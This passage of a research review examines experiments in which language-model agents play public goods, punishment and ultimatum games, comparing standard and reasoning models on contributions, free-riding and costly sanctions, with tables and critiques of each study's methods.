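- A Reluctant Cooperator defects until someone punishes it, then cooperates but never punishes others.
- A Moralist cooperates and punishes defectors, those who fail to punish defectors, and those who fail to punish non-punishers.

Punishing takes k points from the punisher and p points from the target. After each dinner, an agent compares its earnings with those of another agent chosen at random and may copy that agent's strategy. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the number of points by which the other agent is ahead. This chance is 50 percent when the two are level, 73 percent when the other is ahead by one point and 95 percent when it is ahead by three.

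Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixes of eight agents, with ten dinners per run. In one run of each mix, they left p and k unspecified and let the model set the penalties. In the other runs, they fixed k at 1 and set p to 3 or 6.

| Starting mix | Model chooses penalties | p = 3, k = 1 | p = 6, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Moralists, 2 Cooperator-Punishers, 1 Easy-Going, 2 Reluctant | Reluctant Cooperators take over by the second dinner | Moralists and Cooperator-Punishers remain | Only Moralists remain |
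| 2 Moralists, 2 Cooperator-Punishers, 1 Easy-Going, 3 Reluctant | Reluctant Cooperators take over | Only Moralists remain | Moralists and Cooperator-Punishers remain |

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues infer that the model chose penalties too small to cancel the advantage of defecting. A Reluctant Cooperator then got a subsidized premium meal and paid nothing to punish anyone, so it earned more and other agents copied it. Once p was at least three times k, defecting earned less, and agents copied those who did not defect. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers do not report the penalties, which would be needed to confirm it.

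The results from both starting mixes support the same conclusion about weak and strong penalties. The difference between penalties of 3 and 6 is less clear, because each mix was run only once at the higher penalty, and one run ended with only Moralists while the other ended with a blend of strategies. Once nobody defects and everybody punishes, Moralists and Cooperator-Punishers earn the same, and agents switch between the two at random. The runs that ended with only Moralists therefore don't show that punishing non-punishers works better than punishing defectors alone. Easy-Going Cooperators, whom Moralists are supposed to punish, disappeared in all four runs with fixed penalties, but each run started with only one of them.

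The language model also had little influence on the outcome. It followed its assigned strategy in every ordering decision, and a formula determined who copied whom. The experiment mainly shows that Llama-3-70B could carry out these strategies when told to. The model had real discretion over enforcement only in the two runs where it set the penalties, and the punishers disappeared in both.

### Learning whose rules count

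Agents willing to punish still need to agree on what deserves punishment. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) treat this as a coordination problem in *Normative Modules*. Many different rules could work if everyone enforced the same one, and a chief or a court can help by announcing which rule to enforce. A newcomer then has to work out whose announcements the group follows.

They built a farming village in which one or more chieftains announced at the start of every round which fruit to harvest. The established villagers followed fixed scripts and criticized anyone who departed from the group's practice. The newcomer ran on GPT-4, with instructions to "be a good citizen".

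Some newcomers had an extra component, the normative module. Before a newcomer acted, the module prompted the language model to predict whether the community would criticize a given action and whether each chieftain would. A learning algorithm then gave more weight to the chieftains whose judgments matched the community's. In a village where five residents ignored the only chieftain, newcomers with the module almost entirely stopped following that chieftain's orders, while those without it often continued to obey. Where the villagers followed one of several chieftains, newcomers with the module chose that chieftain's fruit at least 90 percent of the time.

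The only sanction in this village was verbal criticism, which took nothing from the critic or the target. Sarkar and colleagues did not model the payoffs from harvesting. Their results concern how an agent learns to comply with a group's rules, and do not establish whether enforcing those rules would be worthwhile.

### Enforcement without instructions

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that experiments like these reveal little about what language models would enforce if left to themselves, because the results follow largely from the payoffs the experimenters chose. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximize their final resources, and Horiguchi and colleagues made survival into the next generation depend on points. Anagnou and Salge accept that many laboratory experiments with people also specify payoffs, but point out that much more is known about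 what people care about outside the laboratory.

The argument is persuasive for agents with assigned strategies or personalities. It is less persuasive for Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, in which three models received the same goal and payoffs but punished at rates ranging from 0.06 to 14.29 percent of encounters. The difference must have come partly from the models themselves. But a donor game cannot show whether they would pay to punish a free-rider when they cannot withhold help instead and another member might pay in their place. None of these experiments recorded whether agents without an assigned strategy or personality chose to punish in a public goods or commons game with costly fines.

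## 2025: reasoning models that give less and often punish less

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning changes language models' willingness to contribute to a common pot or pay to punish someone. They gave the models no strategy or personality. Reasoning models contributed less than standard ones in all five model families they compared. Reasoning models often punished less too, though not in every family or game. Other researchers found in the same year that even reasoning models can punish more readily than people.

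### One decision, with more or less reasoning

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either contribute everything or keep everything. The pot doubles and the players share it equally, so a contributor gets back 50 of its own 100 points. Each player ends with 200 points if all four contribute, but if one keeps its points, it ends with 250 and the others with 150. The model decides only once, but the prompt describes any future interaction as uncertain.

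OpenAI's GPT-4o, a standard model, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then had it write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. It contributed in just under 40 percent of trials with five or six steps, and in 33 percent with 15. In one five-step answer, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the results of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, allowed for uncertainty, and then maximized its self-interest, although the prompt had not asked it to maximize anything.

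Reflection had a similar effect. When Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to consider the outcomes and respond again, contributions fell by 57.7 percent, to about 41 in 100. This result is harder to interpret because asking again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4o nearly always contributed at first, so almost any change of answer would make it look more selfish, and choosing at random would have lowered the rate to 50 percent. The 33 percent rate after 15 steps is well below that, so it is better evidence that reasoning made the model more likely to keep its points.

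### Giving less, by very different amounts

Li and Shirado next compared standard models with reasoning models from the same developers. Their February 2025 preprint covered four pairs. The version they published in November at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, added Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Each model made each decision 100 times.

They used two more games to measure cooperation. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. Each cell below shows the standard model first and the reasoning model second:

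| Models | Points given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Contributed in the public goods game (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
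| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off → on | 50.0 → 9.9 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

The drop appears in all 15 comparisons, but its size varies widely. With its thinking mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 trials, more than DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-30B did without reasoning.

A model can free-ride without reasoning training, as DeepSeek-V3 did. It gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game but rarely cooperated in the two games where all players decided at the same time. Li and Shirado let the models answer in plain text, so a standard model could write some reasoning before naming its choice. If DeepSeek-V3 did this, it differed less from R1 in practice than you would expect from the labels "standard" and "reasoning".

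The Claude and Qwen comparisons are the best controlled, because each uses the same model with its thinking mode off and on. For the other pairs, Li and Shirado assume that models released close together by one company share most of their training data and design. Contributions fell from 99 to 93 in one of the two best-controlled comparisons and from 64 to 0 in the other, so the amount by which reasoning lowers contributions evidently depends heavily on the model.

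The design is flawed because the cooperative choice and the choice to punish were always Option A. A model that tends to pick the first option would look both generous and strict. Li and Shirado acknowledge that later experiments should shuffle the order. This flaw cannot explain all the results, since giving also fell in the dictator game, which has no lettered options.

### Punishing less, with exceptions

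Li and Shirado measured punishment in three further games. In the ultimatum game, a partner proposes how to split 100 points and the model names the lowest offer it would accept. Rejecting an offer leaves both with nothing, so a higher minimum means the model will give up more to punish a stingy partner. In second-party punishment, the prompt states that the model gave its partner 50 points, which were doubled to 100, and that the partner gave nothing back. In third-party punishment, the model sees one player take points from another. In these last two games, the model can spend 6 points to remove 30 from the offender, a five-to-one rate compared with three-to-one in most experiments with people.

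| Models | Lowest acceptable offer | Punished as the victim (of 100) | Punished as an onlooker (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

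In their abstract, Li and Shirado write that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement." Their results support the claim about cooperation much better than the one about norm enforcement. As onlookers, o1, Gemini Flash Thinking and Qwen3-30B punished far less with reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude punished in every trial. R1 also demanded more than twice as much as V3 in the ultimatum game. Li and Shirado acknowledge these differences in the body of the paper and suggest that the effect on punishment may depend on how each developer implemented reasoning.

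The second-party game is the closest of the three to fining a free-rider, because the offender has failed to give and the punisher has lost out as a result. It is also the only one in which all five reasoning models punished less. Four of the five still punished in more than half of the trials. The exception, o1, seldom punished, like GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rates of 13 and 98 suggest that it considers taking someone's points much worse than failing to give, or that it prefers defending others to defending itself. The two games differ in both respects, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

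DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the pot, yet it punished in 79 trials as a victim and in all 100 as an onlooker. It did not choose its 50-point contribution in the second-party game, which was written into the prompt. If R1 made its own choices in a group, it might well fine others for free-riding while free-riding itself.

### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four, in every combination from all GPT-4o to all o1, and ran 100 ten-round games with each combination. After each round, agents learned how many of the others had contributed and what they themselves had earned. They could not fine or reward anyone.

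All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. These group totals appear to exclude the 100 points each member received every round, since a group that always contributes gains exactly 4,000 points over one that never does. Including those points would bring the totals to about 7,932 and 4,740, so the GPT-4o groups had two-thirds more, not five times as much. In a game without fines, a group's earnings depend only on how often its members contribute. The totals therefore follow from the contribution rates, roughly 98 and 19 percent, and are not separate evidence that reasoning harms groups.

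In mixed groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents, contributions began at 57.5 percent and settled below 50. GPT-4o agents gave less as the rounds went by, and their contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents gave somewhat more when grouped with GPT-4o agents, but not enough to make up for this decline. At first, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in their group by free-riding on them, but this advantage shrank as the GPT-4o agents gave less.

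The experiment had no fines, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o agents would have paid to punish free-riders or whether o1 agents would have contributed more to avoid punishment.

### The disputed comparison with people

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper on human cooperation by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. As *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014) explains, Rand and colleagues argued that people learn in daily life that cooperating usually benefits them, so their first impulse is to cooperate and they become selfish only on reflection. In support of this, people who had to decide quickly contributed more than people who had to wait.

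Later attempts to repeat the result have been mixed. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 replications with methods fixed in advance. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, whereas in the original data they had contributed 8.6 points more. The dispute is about whether to exclude people who ignored the time limits, including 65.9 percent of those under time pressure. With them excluded, people under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more. But people who manage to answer in time may already be more cooperative, or may understand the game differently, so excluding the others can create a difference that time pressure did not cause.

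Rand's own review, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants and supported the idea that deliberation undermines cooperation. Isler, Maule and Starmer's *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) also supported it, using improved tests. But Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, pooled 82 experiments with 29,087 participants and found only a small overall effect, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero once they excluded six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion over reason.

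The human finding is too uncertain to lend much support to the finding about language models, which is strong enough without it. GPT-4o and o1 differ by 76 percentage points in the public goods game, nearly nine times the gap in the original human data. Writing out 15 steps of reasoning is also very different from pausing before a decision.

To explain the resemblance, Li and Shirado tentatively suggest that models give spontaneously because developers train them on human feedback that favors considerate answers. They also suggest that the calculated greed comes from reasoning techniques with roots in poker programs, where one player's gain is another's loss. The second suggestion seems a stretch, because developers train reasoning largely on mathematics and coding problems, where nobody loses when the model succeeds. Reasoning models may give less simply because working through the payoffs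 shows that contributing loses money.

### Onlookers stricter than people

Li and Shirado did not test people, so their results cannot show whether o1 punishes too little or GPT-4o too much by human standards. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on third-party punishment. One player splits 30 points with another, keeping 15 to 20. An onlooker with 10 points can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the splitter's earnings. Each participant made 60 decisions, one for every combination of split and points given up, about a new pair of players each time. The study tested 1,017 people and, for each model, 1,017 agents given the age, gender and psychological test scores of those people.

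All four models, including the two reasoning models, punished more than people did. OpenAI's o3-mini had about 12 times the human odds of punishing, and DeepSeek-R1 had about 45 times. People punished more as the split became less equal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then changed little.

A higher price also reduced punishment less among the models than among people. Liu and colleagues calculated the strength of this effect as 0.286 for people, 0.229 for o3-mini, 0.182 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.091 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The reasoning models were therefore closer to people than the standard models were. This fits with o1 punishing less than GPT-4o, though a model that punishes less than another can still be stricter than a person.

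Part of the severity came from the questionnaire, in which participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before each decision. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, both people and models punished less, and the drop was larger for three of the four models than for people. They conclude that models use something like emotion to guide their choices. A more cautious interpretation is that a model that has written down a very negative rating tends to choose an action that matches it. Punishing also had little real cost, since a point was worth only 0.01 yuan to the human participants and was only a number in the prompt for the models.

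*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar 60-decision task with five standard models and 104 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished nearly every unfair split and largely ignored the price. A small version of Qwen-2.5 seldom punished, so standard models are not uniformly strict. GPT-3.5 was among the models closest to people in this study, but Liu and colleagues found it the furthest from them. The two studies share two authors and a task, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in prompts, settings or model versions. This is a reason not to rely on any one model's punishment rate.

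### The effect of a persona

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) deliberately changed the prompt. A GPT-4o agent watched a player with $10 refuse to share any of it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Agents without a persona, meaning an invented background and personality, punished 100 percent of the time, close to GPT-4o's 98 in 100 in Li and Shirado's game. They then gave each agent a persona and had it describe how it weighed fairness against its own earnings. They also prompted agents to think about what kind of person they were dealing with.

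With these additions, 64.8 percent of agents punished when their next partner would hear about it, and 48.9 percent did when the decision stayed private. When the decision was public, the next partner entrusted punishers with 50 percent of its money on average and non-punishers with 41 percent. The punishers also deserved more trust, returning 55 percent of what they received, compared with 45 percent for non-punishers.

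Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point drop to reputation and the remaining 48.9 percent to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. The first inference is sound for these agents, because only the publicity changed. The second is weaker. The rate fell from 100 percent mainly because of the personas, so a different set of personas would have produced a different figure. The figure reflects the mix of personas the researchers wrote at least as much as any disposition of GPT-4o, and it is a poor estimate of how many people would punish in private.

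### From one decision to a lasting group

Researchers who study single decisions can change the price of punishing, the offense or the audience while keeping everything else the same. They can show, for instance, that DeepSeek-V3 barely responds to price, which would be hard to establish in a group whose members keep reacting to one another.

In a group that keeps playing together, however, an agent can gain more from punishing than it loses. In Li and Shirado's second-party game, punishing takes 6 points from the punisher, and a gift from the partner is worth 100. An agent that expected to play again would profit from punishing if doing so raised the chance of one later gift by more than 6 percentage points. Even a selfish agent might therefore choose to punish, but o1 did so in only 4 of 100 trials. It may have assumed that the game was over or that the fine would not work, so this result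 is weak evidence about what o1 would do in a group that it knew would continue.

The onlookers' high punishment rates are also hard to generalize to public goods games. Each of these games had only one possible punisher, so no agent could leave the cost of punishing to someone else, as second-order free-riders do. The offender could not retaliate, and Li and Shirado's agents could not fine anyone who had behaved well. A model that punishes in every trial under these conditions might still leave the fining to others in a group of seven, or join in the antisocial punishment that ruined cooperation in some human groups.

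People's first choices change with experience too. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (2022) describes people who began each new interaction more cooperatively and then followed their partners' behavior. GPT-4o and o1 similarly moved toward each other's behavior in mixed groups.

Cross and colleagues studied a longer game in which the only sanction was exclusion. GPT-4o agents played in groups of four, with new partners every round. Each received 10 points, and the group shared double whatever its members contributed. In one version, agents could pass on gossip about earlier partners and vote to exclude someone for a round, which left that agent with nothing and lowered the multiplier to 1.5. Three full contributors earned 15 points each whether or not they excluded a complete free-rider, so the vote avoided the second-order dilemma that makes fines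 difficult.

When Cross and colleagues added a prompt asking agents for the best way to maximize their long-term earnings, the same model's contributions fell over the six rounds of the basic game but rose when agents could exclude one another. The effect of thinking about self-interest thus depended on whether free-riding had consequences. Reasoning models might likewise give more when they can be fined, but they would first have to join the institution that imposes fines, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that they did so less often than standard models.

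## 2025: choosing between a group with sanctions and one without

Between January and March 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language-model agents the choice that Gürerk's subjects had faced, between a group with fines and rewards and a group without them. They presented the experiment that October at the Conference on Language Modeling in Montreal. Agents running on standard models mostly chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. Agents running on reasoning models chose it less often on average, and two of these models free-rode in more than half of their decisions. The paper's title says that reasoning models become free-riders, but only some did, and even those seem to have contributed generously when they joined the group with sanctions.

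### Three decisions in each round

An agent receives up to three prompts per round. The first describes Group A, the sanction-free institution, and Group B, the sanctioning institution, and asks the agent to join one. The second asks how many of its 20 tokens it will contribute. The agent knows its group but not how many others are in it, although the return on each token depends on that number. In the third, members of the sanctioning institution see what the other members contributed and decide how many punishment and reward tokens to give each of them. Members of the sanction-free institution keep their 20 second-stage tokens.

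In an example from the paper, two agents join the sanctioning institution and contribute 20 tokens between them. The pot grows to 32, so each gets 16. The agent that contributed 15 keeps 5, spends one of its 20 second-stage tokens on a sanction and receives one reward token. It ends the round with 5 + 16 + 19 + 1 = 41 tokens.

Some details of the prompts could affect how selfishly a model plays. The sample history ends each round with the agent's rank, so a model could infer that it was in a competition even though the prompts set no goal. The prompts also give the number of the current round but not of the final round, so agents could not reason backward from the end of the game.

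All seven agents in a game ran on the same model. Most models played five games of 15 rounds, so each made 525 choices of group. To save money, the researchers ran only one game each with o1-preview (about $55 per game) and o3-mini at high effort (about $8), so these two models made only 105 choices each.

### Results by model

The first four models below are standard and the next five are reasoning models. The free-rider column gives the share of contributions that were 5 tokens or fewer.

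| Model | Games | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 36.95 |
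| o3-mini, medium effort | 5 | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 5 | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.83 |
| People (2006 experiment) | – | 18.3 | 92.9% (last round) | – | 1.66 | – |

Every standard model contributed more than every reasoning model, so the gap in contributions is the best-supported part of the paper's claim. The gap is very wide between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, but GPT-4o contributed only about one token more than o3-mini at high effort.

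Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also write that the standard models joined the sanctioning institution more often and earned more, which is true on average but has clear exceptions. o3-mini at medium effort chose sanctions every time and never free-rode. GPT-4o-mini chose sanctions less often than o3-mini did at medium or high effort, and earned less than three of the five reasoning-model entries. The researchers see a correlation between choosing sanctions and earning more, but across the nine model rows it is only about 0.5, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few data points.

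The gap is also hard to attribute to reasoning training, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and the gap may reflect how one company trained its early ones. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is o3-mini, which played at three levels of reasoning effort. Its contributions rose with effort, from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57 tokens. The high-effort figure comes from a single game, so the increase may be chance, but it is the opposite of what you would expect if more reasoning made a model less generous. Li and Shirado provide better evidence that reasoning has this effect, because they tested two models with their thinking modes on and off.

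Standard models don't cooperate in every game either. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests that Guzman Piedrahita co-wrote, GPT-4o often defected in the first round of two of the games, even when the players would meet repeatedly.

The comparison with people also needs some care, because the human figure of 92.9 percent is for the last round, whereas the models' shares are averages over all 15 rounds. Most people began in the sanction-free group and moved after seeing how the two groups fared. Llama-3.3-70B agents chose the sanction-free group only twice in 525 choices, and GPT-4o agents only 13 times. These models ended up in the same group as most people, but they preferred it before they had any evidence that sanctions were beneficial.

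### Four patterns over fifteen rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns:

- **Increasingly cooperative:** all four standard models started with moderate contributions and raised them.
- **No change:** o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about the same amount.
- **Increasingly defecting:** o1-mini's contributions collapsed toward zero.
- **Unstable:** o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and free-riding.

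The last pattern describes just two games, one for each model.

The paper follows one agent from each pattern through a game. The Llama-3.3-70B agent contributed 10 tokens in round 1, 18 in round 3 and all 20 by round 6. The o3-mini agent, at medium effort, contributed 10 in all 15 rounds and never punished or rewarded anyone. It explained each time that everyone else was also giving 10 and that it wanted to maintain the norm. The norm probably began because seven copies of one model all opened with the same number. Each member earned 46 tokens a round, 6 fewer than if they had all contributed everything, but no agent tried giving more. Not all games at medium effort went this well, since average earnings across the five games were only 41.47.

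The o1-mini agent began cooperatively, joining the sanctioning institution in round 1 in the hope of encouraging higher contributions and giving 10 tokens. According to its later summary, the others then fined it so heavily that it ended the round with about −10.71 tokens. It also wrote that the others had been contributing about 10 tokens. If that is right, it had about 46 tokens before sanctions, and losing 57 would take up to 19 punishment tokens. By this account, the agent gave about as much as everyone else, so the fines look more like antisocial punishment than the disciplining of a free-rider.

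In round 2 the agent moved to the sanction-free institution and contributed nothing, reasoning that the others would probably keep giving about 10 tokens. In round 6 it was still citing round 1 as its only experience of sanctions. After that, its five-round history no longer included round 1, but the prompt still repeated the agent's earlier explanations, which mentioned it. By round 10 the other members of its group were also contributing little or nothing, and the agent saw no reason to change.

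This agent deliberately free-rode from round 2 onward, but it did so after an attempt at cooperation had gone badly. In Gürerk's experiment with people, the sanctioning institution survived costly early fines and later attracted others because its members earned more. When most agents leave a group early, as o1-mini agents seem to have done, few remain to attract the others back.

The o1-preview agent changed its mind several times. In round 4 it left the sanctioning institution because contributing nothing in the sanction-free one would guarantee it 40 tokens. In round 8 it returned, contributed all 20 tokens and started rewarding others. It received 12 reward tokens in that round and 19 in the next, when it earned 66 tokens in total. If everyone in its group contributed fully in round 9, each had 52 tokens before rewards, so this agent must have given away only 5 reward tokens, which is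 second-order free-riding with rewards instead of fines. Cooperation in the sanctioning institution later declined. In round 15 the agent said it would contribute 20 tokens but contributed 10.

### Free-riding outside the sanctioning institution

Agents using three of the reasoning models free-rode about as often as they chose the sanction-free institution. Those using o3-mini at high effort chose it 31 times out of 105 and free-rode 31 times. The figures were 55 and 54 for o1-preview, and 378 and 364 out of 525 for o1-mini.

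The agents' explanations suggest that mostly the same decisions are behind both numbers, though these totals don't prove it. The o1-preview agent gave 20 tokens in the group with sanctions in rounds 8 and 9 and nothing in the group without them. If all free-riders contributed zero, the remaining contributions averaged 17.6 tokens for o1-mini, 17.8 for o3-mini at high effort and 19.0 for o1-preview, close to Llama-3.3-70B's overall average of 18.7. These three models therefore seem to differ from Llama mainly in how often they joined the group with sanctions, not in how much they gave once in it.

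The threat of fines may not explain why agents in the group with sanctions contributed, because agents that already planned to give nothing had a good reason to choose the group without fines. To separate the effect of fines from the effect of this choice, the researchers would have had to assign agents to a group or run the same game without any sanctions.

They did vary the rules in other ways. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed one setting at a time for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini and ran a single game with each change. Contributions are percentages of the endowment:

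| Setting | Llama-3.3-70B contribution | o1-mini contribution | o1-mini choosing no sanctions | o1-mini free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (five games) | 93.5% | 26.9% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| Multiplier 1.2 instead of 1.6 | 93.7% | 19.8% | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| Multiplier 2.5 | 94.0% | 7.1% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Punishment costs 1, removes 1 | 94.0% | 30.7% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| Punishment costs 3, removes 3 | 92.3% | 16.7% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
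| Endowment 10 instead of 20 | 94.7% | 49.6% | 49.5% | 51.4% |
| Endowment 40 | 85.8% | 15.1% | 81.0% | 81.9% |

The two right-hand columns differ by at most 3 percentage points in every row, so the link between choosing no sanctions and free-riding was not specific to the original settings.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed nearly everything even when a punishment token removed only one token from its target. People in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment did not raise their contributions over time with fines that weak. Llama's high contributions evidently don't depend on strong fines and may not depend on fines at all.

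The strangest result is that o1-mini's contributions fell from 26.9 to 7.1 percent when the multiplier rose to 2.5, even though contributing had become more worthwhile. In a group of seven, a member loses only 0.64 tokens for each token contributed, compared with 0.77 at the original multiplier. In a group of two, the member gains 0.25 tokens, so even a purely selfish agent should contribute. o1-mini's contributions also fell when the multiplier was lower, and it is hard to think of a consistent strategy that would explain both results.

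Chance may be the better explanation. In the game with the higher multiplier, o1-mini agents chose the sanctioning institution only 13 times out of 105. A few harsh fines in the first round could have driven them out for the rest of the game, whatever the multiplier. Each setting was played only once, so an early accident like this can be mistaken for an effect of the rules.

The free-riding rates with an endowment of 10 can also mislead, though less seriously, because the researchers kept the cutoff at 5 tokens, which was now half the endowment. By this measure, Llama-3.3-70B free-rode in 6.7 percent of decisions, or 7 out of 105. These were probably the seven agents' first-round contributions, because the Llama agent described in the paper also began by giving half of its endowment.

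In another test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project and renamed the institutions the "Independent Group" and the "Accountable Group". Llama-3.3-70B behaved as before, but o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent, even though it still chose the group with sanctions only 28.6 percent of the time. So in at least a quarter of all decisions, o1-mini agents must have contributed more than 5 tokens in a group where nobody could fine them. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the new wording did not significantly change either model's core behavior.

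This was again a single game. Besides changing the story, the new prompts told agents to think about the community's success when choosing a group, and to state each of the first two decisions before explaining it. Any of these changes might have made o1-mini more generous. Still, o1-mini does not have a fixed tendency to free-ride, since it became much less selfish under the rewritten instructions.

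### The reasons agents gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the agents' explanations of their decisions into 15 categories, with more than one category allowed per explanation. The biggest differences were between the cooperative standard models and o1-mini:

| Decision | Reason given | Cooperative models | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to contribute | Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
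| How much to contribute | Nash equilibrium or self-interest | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| How much to contribute | Free-riding on others | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Which group to join | Gaining control over the game | 68.5% | 30.1% |
| Which group to join | Avoiding risk | 5.8% | 36.7% |
| Which group to join | Avoiding complexity | 0.4% | 27.3% |

The researchers describe this as a contrast between pro-social reasoning and self-interested calculation. That description fits o1-mini's explanations for free-riding, but the cooperative models' explanations cited economic reasons nearly as often to support cooperating. This category, which includes maximizing one's payoff but is broader, appeared in 94.5 percent of explanations for choosing a group, both for the cooperative models and for o1-mini. For contributions, it appeared in 86.4 percent of the cooperative models' explanations and 92.0 percent of o1-mini's.

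Some of the cooperative reasoning was wrong. A Llama-3.3-70B agent contributed 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", but in a group of seven, contributing raises the project's earnings and lowers the agent's own in that round. When o1-mini chose to free-ride, it did not make this mistake. The Llama agent's other reason, that a large contribution might influence how others rewarded and punished, is sound if they respond.

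Reasoning models also made mistakes. In round 14, the o1-preview agent wrote that contributing everything would maximize its own earnings regardless of what others did, but it had only worked out the case where it was alone in the sanctioning institution. A lone member gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it contributes, so its own interest matches the group's, but the two conflict once a second member joins.

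These percentages may be unreliable for two reasons. GPT-4o was one of the models in the experiment, so it was classifying some of its own explanations. Also, the explanation an agent writes alongside its decision may not be what caused it. For example, the o1-preview agent's last contribution was half of what its explanation called for.

### What the fines cost

The average earnings in the first table make it possible to estimate how much agents lost to punishment, as with the 2006 experiment. Agents begin with 40 tokens, each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total and rewards cancel out, so without punishment average earnings should be

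40 + 0.6 × mean contribution,

however the agents divide themselves between the two institutions. Any shortfall should be tokens that punishment destroyed. Since each punishment token destroys four in total, the shortfall also implies a number of punishment tokens. This is a calculation from the published averages, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not report these losses themselves.

| Model | Expected earnings without fines | Actual earnings | Lost per agent per round | Implied punishment tokens per member of the sanctioning institution |
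|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.23 | 46.83 | 4.40 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.93 | 41.40 | 7.53 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.60 | 45.71 | 2.89 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.23 | 48.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 47.54 | 36.95 | 10.59 | 3.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 46.64 | 41.47 | 5.17 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 45.57 | 43.71 | 1.86 | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 45.54 | 43.49 | 2.05 | 1.1 |
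| o1-mini | 43.23 | 39.83 | 3.40 | 3.0 |

o3-mini at high effort contributed more than any other reasoning model but earned the least of all nine entries. Its agents ended up with 36.95 tokens per round, although they would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. They were not poor because they free-rode too much. Their contributions should have earned them 7.5 tokens more than universal free-riding, and fines destroyed all of that gain and more.

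GPT-4o contributed less than the other standard models but earned the most, because its agents almost never fined one another. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 5 more tokens per round than GPT-4o's but earned 1.24 less.

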